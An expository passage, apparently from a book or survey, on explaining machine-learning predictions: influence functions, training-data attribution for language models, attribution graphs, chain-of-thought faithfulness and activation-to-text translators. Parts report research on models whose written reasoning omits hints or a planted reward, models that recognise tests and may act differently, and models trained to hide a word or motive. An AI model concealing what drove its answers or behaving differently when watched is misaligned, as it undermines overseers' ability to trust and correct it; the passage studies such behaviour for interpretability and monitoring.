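A counterfactual treats the model as fixed, but the lender's model's weights depend on the loans it was trained on. The most direct way to find out how much one past loan affects a prediction is to train the model again without that loan and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of a million past loans would take a million rounds of training.

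Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern classifiers. Their method uses the loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label of one example. Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples. If $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after removing the training example $z$, the loss on a test input changes by approximately

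$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The gradients here describe the effect of small changes to the model's weights, unlike the gradients in heatmaps, which describe changes to the input. Each part of the formula has its own role:

- $\nabla L(z)$ shows how strongly the training example pulls on each weight. The pull is usually strong for examples that the model fits badly, such as unusual or mislabelled ones.
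- $H$, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse makes the estimated shift small where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place, and large where they do not.
- $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on the test input.

A positive result means the example was helpful, because the model would do worse on the test input without it, and a negative result means the example was harmful.

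For example, suppose a lender predicts that every customer will repay in 50 days, the average of 100 past loans. One of those loans took 150 days. The loss is half the squared error, so $H$ is 1 and the gradient for that loan is 50 − 150 = −100. For a new customer who will take 60 days, the gradient is 50 − 60 = −10. The formula gives (−10)(−100)/100 = 10, so removing the slow loan should raise the loss on the new customer by 10. Without that loan, the average falls to 48.99 days and the loss rises from 50 to 60.6. The estimate is slightly too low because it treats the loss as a straight line.

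For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so it is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of its inverse and the test gradient, which takes far less time and memory. They do this once per test input and can then score every training example quickly.

### What influence scores revealed

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. For a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 training examples with the highest estimated influence.

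The researchers also tested whether the method could find the cause of a known fault. They had data on 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children, three of whom had to return to hospital. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. A model trained on this data wrongly classified many children in the test set. Its weights did not make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. But when the researchers computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

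Influence scores can also show that two models make the same correct prediction in different ways. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine and part of a large neural network to tell dogs from fish, and chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. The support vector machine relied on training photographs with similar pixels. Photographs showing the distinctive markings of the same kind of fish helped the neural network most, along with some photographs of dogs.

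In another experiment with the same neural network, the researchers used influence scores to alter training photographs in ways that people cannot see. They reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, each time by making a different change to just one of the 1,800 training photographs. They measured the effect of each change by retraining the network's last layer on the altered data.

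### Where the estimates fail

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining for networks of many sizes. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the small network that Koh and Liang had used but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

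The estimates also depended on the details of training. In a tiny network trained on the iris data, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, some networks had better estimates without weight decay.

Even for the small network alone, the method's accuracy varied between predictions, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 for different test images. The correlations were also much lower for training examples with modest influence scores than for the most influential ones. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from the 100 examples with the highest scores, so it probably overstates how well the method works for ordinary examples.

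On ImageNet, retraining itself was an unreliable standard. Basu and colleagues trained their network a little longer without removing any examples, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change this large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. Retraining a large network with different random numbers also changes some predictions, as the experiments on medical images showed, so a difference after retraining may have little to do with the missing example.

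### What influence functions estimate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question. They identify three reasons why the formula and retraining disagree:

- Retraining from random weights can lead to a very different network, while the formula describes small changes to the existing one.
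- The formula usually needs an extra term, called damping, to make the Hessian invertible, and this term keeps the weights close to their current values.
- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the network even if no example is missing.

Treating a curved function as a straight line and approximating the inverse Hessian also introduce errors, but Bae and colleagues found these to be much smaller in most networks.

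They therefore define another standard, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and reduces the effect of one example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the network's predictions on the training data. To compare the standards, the researchers removed random examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The rank correlations with the influence estimates were:

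| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

So the estimates were almost useless for predicting the result of training a new network, but fairly good at predicting how the existing one would respond. Predicting the existing network's response is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But it does not show whether a lender would have decided differently if a certain loan had never been in its records, because the lender would then have trained a different model from the start.

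### Faster ways to predict retraining

Removing a larger share of the training data has a clearer effect than removing one example. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use this in *TRAK* to test attribution methods. They train new models on many random subsets of the training data and record each model's output for the input being explained. An attribution method gives each training example a score and predicts a model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. If examples A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and −2, the method predicts a higher output after training on A and B (4) than on A and C (1) or B and C (−1). The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs.

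One way to get a high score is to train models on many subsets of the training data and fit the example scores to the results. This approach, called datamodels, predicts the results of retraining well but can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, while TRAK needs only a handful. TRAK approximates a network by a linear model whose features are the network's gradients, compresses those gradients with a random projection, and applies a standard formula for the influence of examples in logistic regression. In tests on small photographs and a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

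Adding up the scores of individual examples can underestimate their combined effect when the examples duplicate each other. Suppose the training data contain two identical loans, and either one is enough to make the model refuse a certain applicant. A test that removes one loan at a time would give each a score of zero, because the other would still lead to the refusal. The scores add up to zero, although removing both loans would change the decision. This matters for language models because their training data often contain the same fact many times in different words.

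### Language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models. Their method, EK-FAC, approximates the Hessian separately for each layer of the network. The method can divide a training document's influence among its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. Retraining a large model to check these results takes too much computation, so researchers need tests in which they already know the source of an answer.

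Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built such a test from invented facts, such as the output of a function that does not exist. They took a language model with four billion weights and trained it further on documents containing these facts. The model could have learned the answers only from those documents, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

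When each invented function appeared in only one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 differently worded documents described each function, TRAK found less than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced the share TRAK found to almost zero. A simple keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented functions had unique names. It might do much worse in ordinary text, where many documents share the same words.

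Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the methods compute a document's score. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, which may include the ones that state the fact. Its gradient for a token with probability $p$ includes the factor $1 - p$, so a token predicted with 99% confidence gets only a hundredth of the weight it would have without that factor.

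The researchers removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included, a simple method that compares gradients then found all of the right documents, up from 1%. With only one of the two changes, it found 30% or 35%, depending on the change. Removing the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a separate test based on real retraining, but that ratio does not show how close the improved scores are to the true effects.

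*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training examples or changing their weight. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes another method, which adjusts two copies of the model in opposite directions and ranks training examples by how much the model's loss on each one changes in both copies.

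The choice of method can also affect disputes about whose data influenced an answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore the rest. A writer who believes a language model used her work and a company that denies it could each find a method that supports their side. Agreement between several kinds of methods would be stronger evidence, although they could all still be wrong.

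### What people can do with each answer

A refused applicant can act on a counterfactual by correcting her records or changing her circumstances. The lender can easily check it by running the model once on the altered application. But the same change may not work after the model's next update.

She can do much less with an influence score. She cannot remove other people's loans from the lender's data, and she would need the training data and probably many rounds of training to check the score. Showing her the most influential records could also reveal private information about other customers.

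Lenders might instead show an applicant similar past cases, but a case's similarity to hers doesn't show how it influenced the prediction. In one of Koh and Liang's examples, a training image with the same label as the test image made the correct prediction less likely. Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* against explaining decisions by similar cases unless the model decides by comparing cases. In an earlier study of predictions about reoffending, Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of test cases, the model's prediction was the opposite of the label most people with identical features had. Showing a person this mismatch gives them a reason to doubt the decision, but it doesn't show why the model made it.

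Influence scores are more useful to developers, who can change the training data. Koh and Liang reversed the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter and then simulated a person checking them. Checking the most influential emails first uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the most influential examples so far are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

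Doctors could also use this information without changing the model. If a doctor learns that a prediction about a child depends mainly on four earlier children, as in the hospital data, she has good reason to rely on her own judgement, even if the model is highly accurate for adults. Testing changes to the child's own record would not have shown her how little evidence the prediction was based on.

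## Explaining a single answer from a language model

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An answer of 500 tokens is therefore the result of 500 predictions. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values can score the input words for any one prediction, but the scores may explain very little. Suppose a model works through a long calculation in writing and finishes with "so the total is 95". The highest scores for the last token may go to an earlier line where the model had already written 95, and the user still wouldn't know how the model calculated it.

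Word scores also leave out the steps inside the network that lead to a single token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied a small language model that continues "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. A good scoring method might find that "Jordan" and "sport" both matter, but the two words have different effects. "Plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football, while "Michael Jordan" makes basketball more likely and football less likely.

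Researchers can study such steps by tracing the calculation through the network, reading the reasoning that many models write before answering, or translating the network's internal numbers into ordinary language.

### Tracing one prompt through the network

A language model processes its input in layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, a component called attention copies information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token's list separately. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic consider single neurons a poor basis for explaining an answer because many respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

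They therefore trained a substitute for the neuron blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are learned patterns inside the network. Researchers call them features too, but "internal features" avoids confusion with the features of an input. One internal feature might respond to the word "digital", and another to numbers that end in 6. Each reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of the neuron blocks at that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ lists how active the internal features at layer $k$ are, the transcoder's estimate of the neuron block's output at layer $\ell$ is

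$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k},$$

where the matrices $W^{k \to \ell}$ hold learned weights. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the real output, plus a penalty for having many internal features active at once. Without the penalty, an explanation would have too many parts for a person to read. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

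The researchers explain a prediction in five steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and build a copy of it for this prompt alone. In the copy, the transcoder replaces the neuron blocks, the attention patterns stay as they were in the original run, and each layer gets a correction equal to the transcoder's error.
2. They draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the corrections and the likeliest output tokens, and its links show how strongly each node affects later ones.
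3. They prune the graph by removing the nodes and links with little influence on the output.
4. They label the remaining internal features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role.
5. They change some of the internal features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns (and a scaling step that also depends on the input) makes the links simple to calculate. The strength of a link is the source's activation $a_s$ times a weight $w_{s \to t}$, and the total input to an internal feature $t$ is the sum of its incoming links:

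$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}.$$

If one source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, and another has an activation of 1 and a weight of −4, the links are 6 and −4, and the total is 2.

Most internal features affect the output through others, so pruning has to consider indirect paths. The researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all its paths. With the scaled links in a matrix $A$, the influences are

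$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose internal feature A supplies half the input of feature B, and B supplies 0.4 of the output's input. A also has a direct link of 0.1 to the output. A's total influence on the output is then $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes. A looser setting explained more but left 236, which is a lot to read to explain one token.

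### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In one published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Any method that scores the input would presumably show that both numbers matter. The attribution graph shows how the model combines them.

The graph contains several parallel paths. One deals only with the last digits. Internal features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for this pair of endings, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Other paths deal with the approximate size of the numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths lead to the answer 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

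The step that recognises a pair of endings is necessary because a unit that only adds up its inputs can't recognise a sum directly. If such a unit responded to both 1+4 and 2+3, it would also have to respond to 1+3 or 2+4, because the second pair of problems contains the same four numbers as the first and so gives the unit the same total input.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the internal features for the final 6. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if another 9 had replaced the 6. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into such patterns. The graph shows the last-digit and size paths as separate, and the stronger evidence for this is that disrupting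 the last-digit path left the size path mostly intact, while disrupting the size path did not affect the last-digit path.

### What the graphs miss

The transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the small model's neuron blocks. When it replaced them without any corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still reports about 50% for this kind of replacement.

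The corrections make the copy's output always match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. They have no incoming links, so a path traced back to one stops there, and the reader learns only that something unexplained affected the answer. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

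The copy may reach the right output by different steps, so the tests have to use the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, points out that changes made in the copy agree with the graph by definition. Ameisen and colleagues switched off internal features in the original model, compared the effects on other internal features with the graph's predictions, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in both the copy and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer, and the size of an effect in the copy could be badly wrong. A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one.

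Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, which makes graphs easier to read but may hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven internal features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. But the longer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the shorter one did not. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

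The method also doesn't explain attention. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to.

Readability and completeness can also conflict in other methods of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in earlier work had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit reproduces the model's full performance on the task.

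Other groups have since taken up attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended the work. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit-Tracer*, released software that lets others draw the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had grouped internal features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping and labelling. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural differences between the graphs of sound and faulty reasoning steps, which would let a user spot a likely error without reading the whole graph.

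### The reasoning that a model writes down

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and it covers the whole answer. But a model can write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

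$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted option}}.$$

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%, and the reasoning in the other 30 counts as unfaithful. The rate must be corrected for chance, because a model can change its answer when it is asked the same question again. If four of the 40 answers would have changed anyway and their reasoning did not mention the hint, the rate is 10 out of 36, or about 28%.

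In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test by giving models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Chen's team found faithfulness rates as low as 25%.

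The rates vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models from nine families, all with publicly available weights, using six kinds of hint. The gap between the most and the least faithful model was about 50 percentage points. The rates also depended heavily on the type of hint. A rate measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate for another, and like accuracy, it doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a particular answer is faithful.

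Some products show only the final answer, so a user may not see the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* treats the reasoning and the answer separately, since a model may mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In an earlier count across the 12 models, hint-related keywords appeared at different rates in the reasoning and the answers. Someone who reads only the answer could therefore miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

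A related experiment used a reward instead of a hint. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and it did not appear with the public version of the model.

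### What counts as unfaithful

Critics object that these tests treat an omission as proof of unfaithfulness. *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint that favours C might lead a model to examine C first and find a good argument for it. If that argument determines the answer, the written reasoning accurately describes the later steps but omits what prompted them. A test that looks for a mention of the hint would count this reasoning as unfaithful. It can also count reasoning as faithful because the model mentions a hint, even if the hint had no effect on the answer.

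Whether it matters that a model's written reasoning leaves out an influence on its answer depends on what the reader needs. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant and writes that her income is too low. Her file also contains a note that the branch manager dislikes her employer, and the model would have approved her without it. The remark about income may be true, and the model may have used it, but the explanation would still badly mislead her because it omits the note that changed the decision. Someone checking whether a proof is correct, however, has little need to know what led the model to try it.

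Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing it and measuring the effect. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) did this in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* for image generators that write a plan before drawing. They found that one descriptive sentence from an unrelated language model worked about as well as the generator's own plan. Another 2026 study examined language models' activations during reasoning and found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing as if they had not.

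Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it, because the model must then write out the steps that lead to the answer. Recent models need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning in their activations, researchers need ways to read the activations directly.

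### Translating activations into text

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody has a correct translation to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, avoid this problem by translating in both directions. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the text, training minimises the average of

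$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning): it writes several texts for an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor has a squared error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

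This goal does not require the text to be readable, and in early experiments it sometimes turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model reading each of many text snippets would need to predict the next words. Before the main training, they train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. This keeps the text readable, but the verbalizer starts out by imitating another model's guesses about what the activations contain. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

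*Activation oracles*, a related tool, answer questions about an activation, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers train them on cases with known answers. They are more convenient for checking a specific suspicion, but the question can suggest an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

### How researchers check the translations

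One way to check a translation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

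This test might have pushed the model towards a word the researchers had typed. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoids that problem. The researchers edited the text so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model gave odd numbers more often. Changing the activations at random had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, so the translation seems to have captured information the model used to choose its answer.

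Another check is to compare a translation with the results of a different method. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Internal features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the "ends in 92" feature activated by the tool's result.

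Translations have also led researchers to causes they could confirm. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word, as though it were the user's native language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched for such examples and found them without having to compute influence functions.

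Other tests check whether translating activations can uncover something a model was trained to hide. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to conceal a particular word. Translating the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original version revealed the word in most cases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which other AI systems had to discover a model's hidden motive, which it had been trained to have. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could use the translations but not the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

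The hardest claims to check are those about a model's view of its own situation. Anthropic tests its models in invented scenarios, and the results may be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In a widely used programming test, translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations contained signs that it had recognized a test for 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made test questions more realistic, as one would expect if the translations were accurate. But the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule, which counts a case if any one of 50 sampled tokens shows such a sign. In one scenario, these signs appeared in fewer cases in the translations than in the model's written reasoning. Even translations of the activations right next to a written remark about being tested did not mention it.

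### How translations can invent

The translations often contain false details. For the couplet about the carrot, one translation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another included a source that was not in the passage. A reader can catch these errors by comparing the translation with the prompt. Claims about what the model was planning may be just as unreliable, but a reader cannot check them against the prompt.

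Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared only once. Deleting a true claim from a translation also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to be a reliable test for a single translation.

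Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "white jacket" whenever a prompt was a nursery rhyme. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activation well, even though the rhymes had nothing to do with jackets. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false statement.

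Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording the translations, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the text's meaning rather than its exact words. This rules out some kinds of code, but not the kind in the jacket example, which would still work after translation into French.

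Evidence from other systems supports the view that a text can identify an activation without describing it fully or correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes, which are weighted sums trained to detect one property, were better at classifying the same activations, so the activations contained information that the texts left out or got wrong. The same paper cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could still use texts written by another model's verbalizer, with a moderate loss of accuracy. That would be surprising if the texts mainly described internal processing specific to one model.

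It is unclear whether more training makes the inventions worse. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while the translations became more informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard training increased both useful information and unsupported details in three other families of models. The paper proposes rewarding a text for distinguishing between ranges of possible activations instead of recovering a single one. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in invented details.

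The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), is a simpler tool that leaves less room for invention. It lists the concepts that a model could soon put into words at a given point. At each layer, it applies a single linear calculation, based on gradients averaged over many tokens, and produces words instead of sentences. Some of the words can still be spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some kinds of activations contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version mostly discards these gradients and more reliably shows the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

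The computation required also limits how much of an answer researchers can translate. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating every token of a 500-token answer would produce about 250,000 tokens of explanation. Researchers have to choose which tokens to examine, and they may miss the important ones.

These tools have nevertheless become more central to the field as hopes of fully explaining a network have faded. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind turned from fully reverse-engineering models to more immediate safety problems. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining every mechanism in a model has proved difficult, but translating activations into text looks more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools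 for some of its monitoring of deployed models, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

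## What per-instance explanations cannot establish

An explanation can match exactly what a model computed and still tell a person nothing new. If a lender explains a refusal by repeating that the model's score was below the threshold, the explanation is faithful, but the applicant already knew it. Günther and colleagues therefore ask how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond the prediction, in a paper now titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume that the software calculates every explanation exactly and that nobody is trying to deceive, so better software would not remove the limits they find.

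### How much an explanation rules out

The applicant doesn't know the lender's model, but she may know what kind of model it is, such as a decision tree with at most three tests in a row. Many models of that kind would have given her the same prediction. The explanation she receives rules out the ones whose explanation for her case would have been different. The question is whether ruling them out also narrows the possible predictions for other people.

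Günther and colleagues answer it with Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. Pick $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin for each one to give it the label +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs fit these meaningless labels best. The average fit over many repetitions is

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

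where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models and $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $x_i$. Suppose all outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the set always contains a model that fits the labels perfectly, the value is 1, and knowing that the lender's model belongs to the set reveals nothing about its predictions for those $n$ people. If the set contains a single model, the value is 0, because fixed outputs match random labels only by chance. An explanation is informative if it makes this value smaller than the prediction alone does.

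For example, suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns $50,000 a 60% chance of repaying. Suppose also that the gradient at that income is one percentage point per $1,000. If the model is a straight line, this value and slope determine the line, so the applicant can work out the prediction for every other income.

If the model could be any smooth function, the gradient rules out almost nothing. Let $g$ be any smooth function that also gives 60% at her income $x_0$, but has a slope there that is wrong by an amount $c$. The function

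$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + c\,(x - x_0)\,e^{-(x - x_0)^2/w^2}$$

has the right value and the right slope at $x_0$. The added term is never larger than about $0.43\,cw$, so a small enough width $w$ makes it negligible everywhere. If the slope of $g$ was wrong by five percentage points per $1,000 and $w$ is one dollar, no prediction changes by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Practically every pattern of predictions that was possible before the applicant learned the gradient is therefore still possible afterwards.

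Gradients are also uninformative for models that are almost linear but may have tiny, steep ripples, because the slope at one point may come from a ripple. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions; all polynomials; linear functions with small ripples | Linear functions; functions with limited slope and curvature |
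| SHAP (interventional version) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the output at the counterfactual is known |
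| Counterfactual that is provably the nearest | | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

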